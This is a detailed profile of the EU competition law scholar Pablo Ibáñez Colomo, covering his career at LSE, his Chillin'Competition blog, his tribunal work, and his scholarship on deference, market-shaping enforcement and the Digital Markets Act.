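# Pablo Ibáñez Colomo: EU competition law scholar at the London School of Economics

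## Education, academic posts and field of work

Pablo Ibáñez Colomo is a law professor at the London School of Economics and Political Science (LSE) and a specialist in European Union competition law, the rules that stop firms from rigging or closing off markets. LSE also lists him as a visiting professor at the College of Europe, a postgraduate institute in Bruges; a joint general editor of the *Journal of European Competition Law & Practice*; and an ordinary member of the Competition Appeal Tribunal, which hears competition cases in the United Kingdom. He co-edits a blog, *Chillin'Competition*. His research covers what the rules prohibit, especially in digital and telecoms markets, and how the authorities and courts that apply them influence one another.

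### The rules and who enforces them

EU competition law centres on two prohibitions in the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union (TFEU). Article 101 forbids agreements between firms that restrict competition. Price-fixing cartels are the obvious example, but the article also applies to distribution contracts and patent licences. Article 102 forbids the abuse of a dominant market position, though holding such a position is lawful.

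Merger control, governed by a 2004 regulation, is the review of deals in which one firm gains lasting control over another. Above certain turnover thresholds, the firms must notify the European Commission and wait for clearance before completing the deal. These three branches make up the usual syllabus, as in the University of Namur's *European Competition Law in the Information Society*. State aid law restricts governments rather than firms. Under Articles 107 and 108 TFEU, public support that favours certain firms generally needs the Commission's approval. The University of Liège's *The Law and Economics of State Aid* covers these rules.

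The Digital Markets Act (DMA) of 2022 sets duties in advance for the largest digital platforms. The Commission designates the companies that control important platform services as "gatekeepers", and they must then follow these duties without case-by-case proof of harm to competition.

The European Commission investigates firms, decides cases and imposes fines. A firm that disagrees can ask the General Court in Luxembourg to annul the decision, and the loser can appeal to the Court of Justice on points of law. This process can take many years. In 2009 the Commission fined the chipmaker Intel €1.06 billion over rebates to computer makers. The General Court upheld the fine in 2014, the Court of Justice sent the case back in 2017, the General Court annulled the fine in 2022, and the Court of Justice confirmed the annulment in 2024. Ibáñez Colomo had already called the dispute a "perpetual controversy"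 in the title of a December 2014 working paper.

### Madrid, Bruges and Florence

Ibáñez Colomo left Madrid for Paris at 20. "I did not really want to study law", he wrote in *Pablo Ibáñez Colomo* (2014), the biographical page on the blog, adding that teaching and writing mattered more to him than their subject. His official biographies begin with the LLM (a master's degree in law) that he completed at the College of Europe in 2004. He then taught in the College's Law Department for three years.

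In 2006, Ibáñez Colomo published articles on the revival of antitrust law in Argentina and on whether litigants can invoke World Trade Organization law in European courts. He also wrote a commentary with Denis Waelbroeck on *Laurent Piau*, a case about FIFA's rules for football agents. He co-wrote two chapters on State aid in 2007 and, in 2008, a Spanish textbook on competition law with Luis Ortiz Blanco, Jerónimo Maillo and Alfonso Lamadrid, who later co-edited the blog with him. He remained interested in State aid, and his book *The New Law of State Aid and Subsidies* came out in 2026.

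In 2007 he moved to the European University Institute in Florence, a postgraduate university for the social sciences and humanities, to write a doctorate. The following year he spent six months at Stanford Law School as a fellow of the Transatlantic Technology Law Forum, according to the International Bar Association's *Speaker details* for a 2017 conference. His Stanford project compared how Europe and the United States regulate television. Cable and telecoms companies had begun to compete for premium programmes as well as broadband customers, but European rules for electronic communications still excluded television content, as Ibáñez Colomo (2012) noted in *The Impact of Technological Convergence in the Television Sector*. In the project, he also called Europe's use of competition law to fill such gaps "more than questionable", so he was sceptical of it as a substitute for regulation before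 he finished his doctorate.

His thesis, *European communications law and technological convergence*, grew out of the same problem. He defended it on 10 June 2010 under the supervision of Heike Schweitzer. She later co-wrote the Commission's 2019 report on competition policy for the digital era, so his work in Florence is connected to the platform debates through his supervisor as well as its subject. The other examiners were Antonio Bavasso of University College London, Bruno de Witte of Maastricht and Paul Nihoul of Louvain.

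The thesis won the Jacques Lassier Prize, which the International League of Competition Law gives every two years to the best doctoral thesis in competition law and related fields, such as intellectual property. The prize commemorates a former president of the League who was among the first practitioners in continental Europe to see the importance of the EU competition rules. LSE dates the award to 2011, the year Wolters Kluwer published the thesis as a book.

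### London

On 6 September 2010, the competition scholar Nicolas Petit (2010) reported in *Heard on the Grapevine* that Ibáñez Colomo had become a lecturer at the LSE, but marked the news "TBC". The report was correct. By his own account, Ibáñez Colomo arrived in London in 2010, and by the end of 2014 he had lived there longer than anywhere else since leaving Madrid.

He was still an associate professor in September 2017. Six months later Lamadrid (2018), in *Professor Ibañez Colomo*, reported LSE's announcement that he would be a full professor from 1 August 2018. Lamadrid, a friend and co-blogger, called him "the prime academic of his generation". In March 2019 Global Competition Review, a trade publication for competition lawyers, gave him its Academic/Advocacy Excellence Award for his contribution to competition policy in 2018, according to LSE's *Professor Ibáñez Colomo wins GCR 2019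 Academic Excellence Award* (2019). In 2018 he also published *The Shaping of EU Competition Law*, a study of how the Commission and the EU courts respond to each other, based on a database of their decisions. By September 2019 the International Bar Association's *Speaker details* for its Florence conference listed him as holding "a Chair in Law", meaning the full professorship. He was due to discuss whether the digital economy called for new antitrust tools.

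Ibáñez Colomo also held a second chair, the fixed-term Jean Monnet Chair in Competition and Regulation. Jean Monnet chairs are part of a European Commission programme that supports teaching and research on the EU, and professors hold them in addition to their ordinary posts. LSE's *Professor Ibáñez Colomo awarded Jean Monnet Chair in Competition and Regulation* (2020) appeared on 18 August 2020. LSE's *Jean Monnet Chair in Competition and Regulation* dates the award to September 2020 and gives its term as 2020 to 2023. The chair has therefore ended, although his biographies on the blog and at the Brussels School of Competition still include it.

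The grant led to two new postgraduate modules, two short courses for professionals and a yearly research workshop. The first workshop, held on Zoom in May 2021, had participants from eight universities. The second, in May 2022, covered empirical methods. The last, a year later, covered the role of scholars in a changing discipline, and gender and diversity in academia. Participants also critiqued three draft papers at each of the last two workshops.

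The grant came from the European Commission, whose decisions he spends much of his time assessing. LSE's page carries the standard notice that the Commission's support is not an endorsement of the content, and a teaching grant is very different from a fee for an opinion. Independence matters in competition law because companies with pending cases have good reason to want a professor's support. In 2014, Ibáñez Colomo stated that he did not consult, write expert reports, appear as an expert witness or produce paid-for papers, and that he gave his views only when nobody was paying for them. He said that most of his income came from LSE, with much smaller sums from the College of Europe, the Instituto de Estudios Bursátiles in Madrid and the European University Institute. He also disclosed a gift of three bottles of white wine from the Academy of European Law in Trier. The statement is old and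 self-reported, but it remains on the page next to his professorial title.

### Teaching

At LSE he runs *Advanced Competition Law*, a half-unit course for master's students that had 61 students in 2024/25. The course began under the Jean Monnet Chair as "Competition Law, Technology and Intellectual Property", and it compares US antitrust law with EU law. Topics for 2025/26 include online distribution agreements, the role of innovation, and private enforcement (lawsuits by victims of an infringement rather than action by an authority). The indicative reading is his *The New EU Competition Law* (2023). The other module from the Jean Monnet years covers the law and economics of network industries (telecoms, energy and transport), where competitors often depend on infrastructure that one of them owns.

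The short courses are for practitioners. LSE's course announcement, *Advanced EU Competition Law*, lists four online sessions on Fridays in November and December 2026, totalling 16 hours and costing £1,500. The sessions cover, in order, agreements, abusive practices, digital markets (including the interaction between competition law and regulation) and mergers. Planned topics for the merger session include *Illumina/Grail* and *Towercast*, two cases about when authorities may examine deals that fall below the usual thresholds, and newer theories about acquisitions that strengthen a company's whole "ecosystem" of products. The Commission is rewriting its merger guidelines. In Law360's *EU Merger Overhaul Gives New Weight To Deal Efficiencies*, lawyers at Slaughter and May describe the draft as a recalibration that gives more weight to a deal's benefits for innovation and investment.

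The companion course exists because he noticed that many lawyers pick up State aid "along the way", as Ibáñez Colomo (2026) put it in *LSE Short Course on State Aid and Subsidy Regulation (Feb 2026 edition)*, and so may never learn the basics properly. He limits attendance to about 25 so that discussion can shape each edition. The February 2026 programme covered the treaty rules, the UK's Subsidy Control Act 2022 and the EU's Foreign Subsidies Regulation, which lets the Commission act against subsidies that non-EU governments give to firms active in the EU.

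Sources differ on what he teaches at the College of Europe in Bruges. The College's page *Pablo Ibañez Colomo* lists him as a visiting professor in its European Legal Studies Department. LSE names one course there, *Droit des industries de réseau*, on the law of network industries, while the Competition Appeal Tribunal says he teaches "the core competition law module". The College's 2025–26 catalogue lists a compulsory 40-hour course, *EU Competition Law and Regulation*, under Bernd Meyring's name. The tribunal's description may be out of date or may refer to another course. The network industries course is closer to his specialism, since it covers telecoms regulation, the subject of his doctorate.

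He has also held visiting professorships at Aix-Marseille University in France, the Instituto Tecnológico Autónomo de México, Kobe University in Japan and Torcuato di Tella University in Argentina.

### The 2026 prize

In March 2026 he received an Antitrust Writing Award for "Judicial review in EU merger control: towards deference on issues of law?", published in *European Law Open* in 2025. The jury chose it as the best article in the Mergers category, according to LSE's *Pablo Ibáñez Colomo wins an Antitrust Writing Award* (2026). George Washington University and Concurrences, a competition law publisher, run the awards, which covered more than 600 articles that year. There are many categories, for practitioners as well as academics, and one law firm, White & Case, had seven articles on the 2026 shortlists. The jury consists of enforcers, academics and practising lawyers, so the prize reflects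 the opinion of people who work with merger law as well as those who study it.

The question in the article's title concerns the division of labour between the Commission and the courts. EU judges have long given the Commission some latitude on complex economic assessments, such as forecasts of prices after two mobile operators merge. On questions of law, however, the judges are supposed to decide for themselves what the legal test is, and the Commission has to meet it. If the courts began to defer on the law too, the Commission would help set the standard by which they judge its own decisions. This would affect companies quickly, because many abandon a blocked deal instead of waiting years for a judgment. Ibáñez Colomo had already examined how far the EU courts defer to the Commission in *The Shaping of EU Competition Law*, and had returned to merger cases in a 2021 article, "EU Merger Control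 Between Law and Discretion".

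## The journal, the blog and the tribunal

Ibáñez Colomo often uses the blog *Chillin'Competition* to publish his first thoughts on a new judgment. The blog was already five years old when he became one of its editors. Nicolas Petit, who had reported Ibáñez Colomo's move to LSE in 2010, started it in September 2009. On 8 October that year, in *Introducing Guest Blogger*, Petit (2009) invited Alfonso Lamadrid, then a master's student at Harvard, to contribute. Petit wanted the blog to be insightful, but also "relaxed and open to new ideas". Lamadrid stayed with the blog, and in *Chillin'Competition celebrates 1st Year* (Lamadrid, 2010) he reported nearly 70,000 visits and signed the post for himself and Petit.

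In February 2014 Petit began six months at the Commission's competition department and stopped posting. Chillin'Competition's *An announcement and a nomination* (2014) had reported the move in January. On 3 October Petit (2014) announced in *Exit*, using merger-control terms, that the blog was moving "from joint to sole control". Three days later Lamadrid wrote on Chillin'Competition (2014) that he had been thinking of quitting too, and counted 960 posts and 800,000 visits in five years. He decided to continue, but he did not think a practising lawyer should run the blog alone.

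On 8 October 2014, Lamadrid (2014) announced in *A new kid on the blog* that Ibáñez Colomo, who had been writing for the blog for a few months, was joining as editor. Lamadrid called him an independent academic "whose ideas often differ from mine". Ibáñez Colomo had taught Lamadrid in Bruges, and Lamadrid had first met Petit through him, at a competition law course in Madrid.

"Co-editor" is therefore the accurate title, and Ibáñez Colomo uses it himself. Some other websites have described his role less accurately, in extracts that the blog reproduces beneath his biography from pages linking to it. In one from November 2016, the writer calls him the blog's founder, and in a Serbian one from January 2018, he shares that title with Lamadrid.

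### What the blog publishes

Commentary usually follows a judgment within days or weeks. Ibáñez Colomo posted *The hack-trick of football judgments and Article 101(1) TFEU (I)* on Chillin'Competition on 31 July 2026, the same month as two of the three judgments it covers. A week earlier he had posted his initial views on that month's *Android* judgment. He presents posts like these as first instalments and asks readers to respond.

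He also uses the blog to test drafts. On 17 July 2026 he posted a paper on disinformation about green technologies and asked for comments before sending it to a journal. He argues that makers of established products may have a commercial reason to spread false claims about heat pumps, electric cars or alternatives to meat, and that competition law could apply when they do. The closest precedents concern drug companies that disparaged rival medicines.

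He had discussed those precedents in two posts in January, hinting that the reason for his interest would soon become clear. He argued there that disparagement by a dominant firm should be an abuse "by object", which an authority can prohibit without proving harmful effects. The Court of Justice already treats an agreement to spread misleading information about a competing product this way, and he saw no reason to be more lenient when a dominant firm acts alone.

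Those posts were also aimed at the Commission, which was drafting guidelines on exclusionary abuses and preferred labels such as "naked restrictions" to "by object". Some commentators resist the "by object" label because a dominant firm can always try to prove that its conduct could not exclude anyone, and they assume that parties to an agreement with an anticompetitive object have no such defence. Ibáñez Colomo replied that these parties do have one if they can show that competition was impossible anyway. He cited *E.On Ruhrgas*, in which this argument led to the partial annulment of a Commission decision.

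The blog also organises conferences and had held three by the end of 2017. At the 2016 conference Ibáñez Colomo moderated a panel that included Antonio Bavasso, one of his doctoral examiners.

Its writing prize commemorates Rubén Perea Molleda, a College of Europe graduate who died on 1 April 2020, just before starting a career in competition law. Students, early-career academics, officials and practitioners may enter if they are under 30 on the submission date, with some flexibility for people with unusual career paths. For the 2027 edition, Chillin'Competition asks for an unpublished, single-author paper of no more than 10,000 words by 15 November 2026. Papers may cover any competition law topic, including State aid, mergers and the DMA.

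Entrants upload their papers to the submission site of the *Journal of European Competition Law & Practice* and mark them for the award. The journal publishes the winner and selected other entries in a dedicated issue. The eight jurors named in Chillin'Competition's *Announcing the 6th edition of the Rubén Perea Writing Award* included Lamadrid but not Ibáñez Colomo. The jury's criteria were clarity, depth of research and innovativeness. Pablo González Casín had won the previous edition with a paper on airline cooperation in Europe and the United States.

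### Three football judgments

Ibáñez Colomo has written about football since his 2006 commentary on *Laurent Piau*. His post of 31 July 2026 is a good example of how he reads cases. Article 101 covers agreements that restrict competition by "object" or by "effect". Authorities have to prove harm only for restrictions by effect, so the classification can decide a case.

*Tondela*, from April 2026, concerned a no-poach clause, a promise by employers not to hire one another's staff. *RRC Sports*, from July, concerned rules that could reasonably be called price-fixing. Some lawyers would classify both as restrictions by object because of their form alone. Ibáñez Colomo calls this the "object-box approach" and argues that the Court has rejected it again. In his account, the Court identifies an agreement's rationale by considering its content, aims, and economic and legal context together.

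He supports this with older cases. In his view, *Delimitis*, a 1991 judgment about beer supply contracts, established that an agreement meant to align the parties' incentives is not restrictive by object. *Cartes Bancaires*, a 2014 judgment about a French bank card system, applied the same principle to the governance of joint ventures. He treats the football bodies in *RRC Sports* and *ROGON*, the other July judgment, as a particular kind of joint venture, so he considers both outcomes "already foretold".

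He then distinguishes examining an agreement's context to understand why the parties made it from measuring its effects on the market. Under *Wouters* and *Meca-Medina*, some professional and sporting rules can escape the prohibition if they pursue a legitimate aim proportionately. He notes that this reasoning has not applied to restrictions by object since the *Superleague* judgment of 2023.

Ibáñez Colomo had already drawn the same line between context and effects on Chillin'Competition in April 2025, about a week after an Advocate General's opinion in *Teva*, a case about payments to delay cheaper generic drugs. He therefore did not invent the distinction with hindsight to fit the football cases. His claim that the case law has become clear and predictable is harder to accept in full. He acknowledges a dispute in the national proceedings about whether the rules in *RRC Sports* amounted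 to price-fixing, so the answer was not obvious to everyone beforehand. He also says little in the post about the clauses themselves and leaves the detailed analysis for later.

### Editing the journal

Ibáñez Colomo and his fellow editors shape Oxford University Press's *Journal of European Competition Law & Practice* partly by commissioning special issues. On 25 April 2025, the week the European Commission found that Apple and Meta had breached the Digital Markets Act, he posted a call for papers on the Act. The journal had last covered the subject before the Act was adopted, when it published his analysis of the draft.

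The editors suggested topics such as gatekeeper designation, judicial review, private lawsuits and comparisons with other legal systems. Authors had two weeks to send an abstract of up to 250 words explaining the issue, their angle and what the article would add. They also had to disclose any actual or potential conflict of interest. The editors said they would choose abstracts for diversity and balance, and wanted new authors and economic as well as legal perspectives. Finished articles, ideally of 7,000 to 10,000 words, were due by mid-July.

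Authors could send proposals to Ibáñez Colomo or to Gianni De Stefano, who had a European Commission email address. The Commission enforces the DMA, so conflicts of interest could arise for those receiving proposals as well as for authors. Two members of the Commission's staff also worked with Lena Hornkohl to prepare a special issue on gender and competition law, which came out the following month. Its nine articles covered subjects such as cartel governance and the pricing of women's healthcare products.

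### Independence and disclosure

Ibáñez Colomo refuses consulting work, expert reports and paid-for papers to protect his independence. He describes a life of teaching and research as a privilege that obliges him to protect that independence and to engage with the wider public. He also follows the declaration of ethics of the Academic Society for Competition Law (ASCOLA), which deals with disclosing interests. When he posted the paper on green technologies, he said he had nothing to disclose under the declaration.

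Many people who write about competition cases also advise companies involved in them. Disclosure matters because readers cannot tell from an argument alone whether the author held that view before taking on the client. Ibáñez Colomo goes beyond disclosure by turning down such advisory work.

His co-editor, Alfonso Lamadrid, is a practising lawyer who heads the Brussels office of the law firm Garrigues and has acted in more than 80 cases before the EU courts, according to his profile on Chillin'Competition. He represented Google in *Android* and *Android Auto*, both of which Ibáñez Colomo has discussed on the blog, and a technology trade association in *Google Shopping*. He has also represented the Commission in litigation over a steel cartel. Each post names its author and Lamadrid's profile lists these clients, so readers can take them into account when judging the posts. But the no-consulting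 policy applies only to Ibáñez Colomo.

### The Competition Appeal Tribunal

On 2 June 2023 the Competition Appeal Tribunal (2023) announced his appointment as one of thirteen new Ordinary Members, for eight years from 5 June. The role pays £400 for each day worked, so the tribunal should be added to the list he wrote in 2014 of institutions that pay him. Ordinary Members decide cases. Two sit on each panel with the President or another chair, and the tribunal chooses them for their expertise in law, business, economics, accountancy or related fields.

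The tribunal hears appeals against decisions by the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), the UK's competition regulator, and by industry regulators. It also hears challenges to public subsidies and claims for damages, including claims on behalf of large groups of consumers. In 2025 it gained the power to review CMA decisions under the UK's new digital markets law. Parties can appeal the tribunal's decisions on points of law, with permission.

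The Competition Appeal Tribunal's *Annual Report and Accounts 2024/2025* (2025) lists 81 judgments. Ibáñez Colomo sat on the panel for one of them, *Up and Running v Deckers*. Deckers distributed HOKA running shoes through a selective system, in which a supplier sells only to approved retailers. In October 2024 the panel found that Deckers had operated the system in breach of the UK equivalent of Article 101 and that the retailer Up & Running had lost money as a result. It refused to order Deckers to supply the shoes, because damages were an adequate remedy and the two companies seemed unlikely to be able to work together. The panel left the amount of damages for a separate trial, and in March 2025 the Court of Appeal gave Deckers permission to appeal.

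He also sat on the Competition Appeal Tribunal panel that heard a subsidy case on 15 April 2026, the day before his book on State aid and subsidies came out. In *Mr Graham Thomas & Others v Durham County Council* (2026), a property developer and his companies challenged grants for the regeneration of Bishop Auckland, a town in north-east England. The panel struck out their competition claim at the hearing, after their barrister accepted that they could not pursue it as drafted. The subsidy claim concerned £2 million for a building project and £3.1 million for a hotel, but the council had not made a final decision on either grant.

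In an earlier case, *Weis*, the tribunal had treated an approval "in principle" as a reviewable decision. The Durham panel disagreed. Under the Subsidy Control Act, a public authority must assess a subsidy against a set of principles before deciding to give it, and it can rarely finish that assessment until the terms are settled. A challenger's right to request information also begins only once the authority has given the subsidy. If the tribunal accepted earlier challenges, it would have to put them on hold indefinitely, although Parliament had set short deadlines to keep these cases moving quickly.

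For these reasons the panel held that only a final decision is open to review, even if the authority has not yet signed the grant agreement. It struck out the claim instead of pausing it because the claimants would have to rewrite it once the terms were known. They can apply again if the council approves the grants. The judgment was unanimous and all three members signed it, so the reasoning cannot be attributed to Ibáñez Colomo alone.

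## From television and telecoms to the Digital Markets Act

Ibáñez Colomo's own views are easier to find in his books and articles, where he moved from television to digital platforms. His work in Florence began with the practical problem that competition authorities sometimes end up doing a regulator's job.

### Competition law used as regulation

In ordinary competition enforcement, an authority finds that a firm has broken the law, usually fines it and tells it to stop. A telecoms or energy regulator acts in advance and can order a named company to open its network to rivals, set the price of access and supervise the arrangement for years. Ibáñez Colomo speaks of competition law "as regulation" when an authority uses Articles 101 and 102 to impose the kind of duties a regulator would.

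In 2006, for example, the Commission used a simple prohibition to shape how a market worked. It closed a case about the sale of English Premier League broadcasting rights after the league accepted binding auction rules, which prevented any single broadcaster from buying all the live matches.

In "On the application of competition law as regulation", an article in the *Yearbook of European Law*, Ibáñez Colomo (2010) looked for the conditions that lead to such outcomes. He argued that it is artificial to distinguish competition law from regulation by the features associated with regulation, since competition law acquires those features under certain economic conditions. He also examined the risk that authorities would use competition law for objectives foreign to it. A company facing a large fine can't easily object if the authority asks for something the treaty does not require.

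Gaps in the rules for television made this use of competition law more likely. In the prize-winning thesis behind his 2011 book, *European Communications Law and Technological Convergence*, Ibáñez Colomo (2010) compared how television and telecoms law changed after technology blurred the line between the two industries. For telecoms, EU legislators wrote a new framework from scratch and meant it to last. For television, their reaction was "defensive". They changed the old rules slowly and piecemeal, the legislation stayed unstable, and competition law dealt with some of the problems they had neglected.

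He concentrated on "conflict points", the areas where television rules, telecoms rules and competition law overlap. *Deutsche Telekom* is a well-known example. The German telecoms regulator had approved the company's charges, but in 2003 the Commission fined it anyway, because the gap between its wholesale and retail prices was too small for rivals to compete profitably. The EU courts upheld the decision, so a company could follow its regulator's instructions and still break competition law.

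Ibáñez Colomo concluded from these overlaps that regulating television or telecoms in isolation was "artificial and unsustainable". He also concluded that legislators should separate their objectives, such as a diverse media, from the tools they have traditionally used to reach them, because some tools cope with changing technology better than others. The book also dealt with "bottlenecks", the parts of a supply chain that every competitor has to pass through, and he used the same term for digital platforms ten years later.

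### How institutions shape the law

In the United States, most antitrust cases are private lawsuits before generalist judges. These judges have to consider whether a court could supervise the remedy, which can influence whether they find the conduct unlawful. In *The Shaping of EU Competition Law* (2018), Ibáñez Colomo asked how Europe's very different system had affected its law. The Commission is an expert body that chooses its own cases, and it has been willing to impose difficult remedies. In its two Microsoft cases, it made the company share technical information with competitors and carry their applications in its operating system.

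Ibáñez Colomo warned that an expert agency acting as both investigator and decision-maker could put its policy goals ahead of predictability, particularly if the courts defer to it, even though it might be expected to make fewer mistakes than generalist judges. Lawyers usually treat this combination of roles as a question about the right to a fair hearing. He thought it also affected the content of the law, because biased and unchecked decisions would make the rules inconsistent over time.

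Ibáñez Colomo thought that counting the Commission's losses in court was an unreliable way to measure deference, since judges will naturally uphold a careful decision that follows the case law. Instead he read the cases and built a database, partly out of frustration that no reliable one existed. He covered restrictions of competition, abuse of dominance and the test for mergers. For the two treaty prohibitions, he counted how many decisions firms challenged, how often the meaning of the prohibition was at issue and who won.

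He then defined "operational benchmarks", which set out the different ways the Commission and the courts could interpret each provision. With these he could see when either changed its approach, even when the result stayed the same. His clearest example is *Microsoft I*. Under an earlier judgment, *Magill*, a refusal to license intellectual property had to prevent the emergence of a "new product" to be abusive. The Commission never tried to show this in Microsoft's case, but the General Court still upheld its decision.

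The courts have also led the way at times. In *Law, policy, expertise* (2023), Ibáñez Colomo notes that the General Court tied "collective dominance" to the economic concept of tacit collusion, in which firms keep prices high without an explicit agreement.

He concluded that the case for deference is incomplete if it ignores how authorities adapt to the courts' behaviour. Paul Daly, an administrative lawyer who defends deference, spoke at the book's launch and later responded in Administrative Law Matters' *Summer Reading III* (2018), where he wrote that he was "listed as one of the accused". Daly thought the research was important and the method useful for studying other regulators, but he disagreed about what the research had shown.

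Ibáñez Colomo had found that mainstream economics changed the law over time. Daly thought this supported deference, which is meant to give agencies room to learn from experts, although he conceded that economists had also influenced the judges directly. He also argued that changes of position don't on their own prove that deference had done harm. To show that, someone would have to examine how well the Commission justified each change. This objection is fair, because the benchmarks can show that the Commission changed its mind but not whether it had good reason to.

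### Fifty years of Commission decisions

Andriani Kalintiri, now an academic at King's College London, was a research assistant on the database and became Ibáñez Colomo's co-author on a second project. *The evolution of EU antitrust policy* (2020) covers every formal Commission decision under Articles 101 and 102 from 1966, the year of the Court of Justice's two founding judgments in the field, to the end of 2017. They sorted the decisions into four categories, which Ibáñez Colomo explained in Chillin'Competition's *NEW PAPER* (2020).

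| Category | Typical cases | Main features |
|---|---|---|
| Detection-deterrence | Cartels | Clearly unlawful; the difficulty is finding them and deterring others |
| Trade-enabling | Export bans and exclusive sales territories | Concern trade between member states in a single brand |
| Market-protecting | Exclusive distribution, franchising | Lawful or not depending on context; an order to stop is enough |
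| Market-shaping | Compulsory licences, access to infrastructure, break-ups | Depend on context, and the firm must change its product, structure or business model |

In the early decades the Commission pursued a mixture of the first three categories and rarely tried to reshape a market. From 2005 it concentrated on cartels and on market-shaping cases. For instance, it required Microsoft to redesign its products, and the German energy group E.On had to sell parts of its business. The traditional cases about trade between member states had almost disappeared by the end of 2017.

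Ibáñez Colomo and Kalintiri concluded that enforcement had become "policy-driven rather than law-driven". In its formative period, the Commission seemed to choose cases that would clarify when ordinary commercial agreements were lawful. By 2017 it was producing far fewer such precedents.

Some of the change may have had little to do with the Commission's preferences. Until May 2004, companies could notify their agreements and ask for an exemption, so the Commission had a steady supply of ordinary distribution contracts to rule on. The reform that ended this system also gave national authorities a much larger role in applying the EU rules, and a database of Commission decisions leaves out the cases that moved to those authorities.

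But Brook's *Priority-Setting as a Double-Edged Sword*, which draws on about 1,700 enforcement actions by the Commission and five national authorities, supports the view that policy influences the selection of cases. Brook argues that the 2004 reform moved wider public policy considerations from the legal test under Article 101 to the choice of which cases to pursue, whereas many lawyers believed it had removed them from the article's enforcement.

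Ibáñez Colomo expected market-shaping cases to continue, especially in digital markets, but thought action against cartels might decline. He and Kalintiri plan to revisit the question in 2030.

### Competition law for a knowledge-based economy

In *The New EU Competition Law*, Ibáñez Colomo (2023) argues that these changes break with the consensus of the early 2000s. Under that consensus, authorities were supposed to judge conduct by its economic effects, with efficiency and consumer welfare as the main concerns. They had also developed their methods in an industrial economy, where a typical case might concern how a manufactured product was distributed. In a knowledge-based economy, a firm's power is more likely to come from software or patents, so an effective remedy may have to interfere with intellectual property or product design.

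In a 2024 review for Jotwell, Shubha Ghosh summarises the book's argument about intellectual property. Many people can use a piece of music or technical knowledge at once without using it up, so a monopoly over it can restrict its spread and hold back later inventions. This gives the Commission a reason to intervene, even though the owner has a legal right to exclude others.

Ghosh also describes a move from efficiency alone towards redistribution, with the Commission's cases against Google as the main example. US courts have been more willing to leave product design to the companies. Ghosh admires the book but notes that it says little about parallel developments in American antitrust, where the authorities had by then sued Google, Amazon, Apple and Facebook.

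Ibáñez Colomo is not the only scholar to suggest that the old consensus has ended. *Towards a Fourth Paradigm in European Competition Policy?*, a history of the years 1957 to 2023, describes a consumer welfare period giving way from 2015 to one concerned with excessive market power. It uses "paradigm" to mean a set of ideas, whereas the 2020 study uses the word to mean a type of case.

His work extends beyond platforms. According to LSE, his 2026 book on State aid covers subjects such as tax rulings for multinationals and the emergency support governments have given since the COVID pandemic.

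### What he expected of the Digital Markets Act

The Commission proposed the DMA in December 2020. Its supporters argued that competition cases against large platforms took too long and that the remedies often failed to revive competition. Ibáñez Colomo introduced an analysis of the draft in *NEW PAPER*, a February 2021 post on Chillin'Competition, and later published it as *The draft digital markets act*. He compared the draft with competition law and with the telecoms rules he had studied for his doctorate.

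The draft's fixed list of obligations, he observed, put gatekeepers in much the same position as firms that had already lost a competition case.

Ibáñez Colomo thought the DMA and telecoms regulation were less alike than they seemed, though the DMA's supporters could cite telecoms as a precedent for regulating in advance. Legislators had intended the telecoms rules to last only until competition law was sufficient on its own. National regulators also had to show that an intervention was necessary and proportionate before imposing it. The DMA had no planned end, and gatekeepers had to work out for themselves how to comply.

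He worried that this gave the Commission a great deal of freedom. The draft used its own concepts rather than those the courts had developed in competition law, so it was unclear what would limit the Commission's choices. Companies could challenge their designation as gatekeepers in court, but he thought the regime's design would discourage them. He also asked whether legislators could define the DMA's two objectives, fairness and contestability (whether newcomers have a realistic chance against an established platform), independently of the EU treaties.

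That October he turned from legal design to results in *Will the DMA deliver on its promises?* (2021), a Chillin'Competition piece subtitled "markets do not become contestable by decree". He recognised that one of the DMA's aims was traditional, since both competition law and telecoms regulation try to stop a firm from using its control of a bottleneck to take over neighbouring markets. But he feared that the regime promised too much. If it fell short, he wrote, people might blame the regulator for a lack of will when nobody could have achieved the regime's aims.

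Two days later, he added on Chillin'Competition that obligations do not become "self-executing by decree" either. A guest author on the same blog called his points "reasonably sceptical" and argued with them in a friendly reply.

### The Act in operation

The DMA entered into force on 1 November 2022 and began to apply in May 2023. White & Case's *The Digital Markets Act (DMA) goes live* likens the obligations to a list of past and current competition cases. The first gatekeepers had to comply by March 2024, as Hausfeld's *The EU Digital Markets Act* notes. The decisions against Apple and Meta in April 2025 bore out Ibáñez Colomo's view that the obligations would not enforce themselves.

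His prediction that legal challenges would be less frequent under the DMA than under competition law or the telecoms rules is harder to assess. By April 2025 the EU courts had delivered their first judgments on the DMA, so some companies were willing to sue, but a few early cases are not enough to show how frequent challenges will be.

Tzanaki and Nowag take a more favourable view of the institutional design. In March 2026 they described a system of "cooperative" compliance in which the regulator and the companies talk to each other, whereas antitrust law relies on punishment. Ibáñez Colomo had focused on who bears the burden under the same arrangement. Dialogue may well produce better solutions than a fine, but a company is not an equal partner when it negotiates with the body that can punish it.

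EsadeGeo's *Implementing the Digital Markets Act* (2026), a policy brief from a Spanish business school, also criticises the DMA, arguing that identical duties for gatekeepers with different business models may penalise companies that compete by being different, for example by offering more privacy. But Esade considers the DMA's objectives and its system for designating gatekeepers well founded, credits the obligations with early results, and recommends targeted adjustments rather than a major rewrite.

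It is too early to say whether the DMA has underdelivered. *DMA@2* (2026), by the Brussels think tank CERRE, says that the full effects will take years to appear because gatekeepers are still changing their behaviour and users need time to respond. It recommends preparing a proper evaluation framework for the 2029 review. Ibáñez Colomo published two more pieces on the DMA in his journal in 2026, "Implementing the Digital Markets Act" and "The Digital Markets Act: a new reality in the enforcement landscape".

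### When an order to stop is not enough

Remedies have become more important as the Commission has taken on more market-shaping cases. In April 2025 Ibáñez Colomo explained on Chillin'Competition that a simple order to stop the conduct works well in markets with several large competitors, which can benefit immediately. Many digital markets have a monopoly or near-monopoly, sometimes at more than one level of the supply chain. By the time the Commission decides, the excluded rivals may have closed and their customers may have settled with the dominant firm. Authorities therefore turn to more regulatory measures, such as granting access, controlling prices or separating parts of a business.

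Some lawyers want to go further and use "restorative" remedies, which would at least recreate the competitive conditions that existed before the infringement. Ibáñez Colomo finds very little support for such remedies in the case law on Articles 101 and 102, although many recent writers assume that EU law already allows them.

He begins with *AKZO*, a 1991 judgment that others often cite in favour of restoration. AKZO, a Dutch chemicals company, had offered selectively low prices to the customers of a much smaller rival, ECS. The Commission ordered it not to make selective price cuts. This measure was meant to end the abuse effectively and prevent AKZO from repeating it, and the Court of Justice said explicitly that it was not meant to give ECS back the customers it had lost. A truly restorative remedy would have had to do more.

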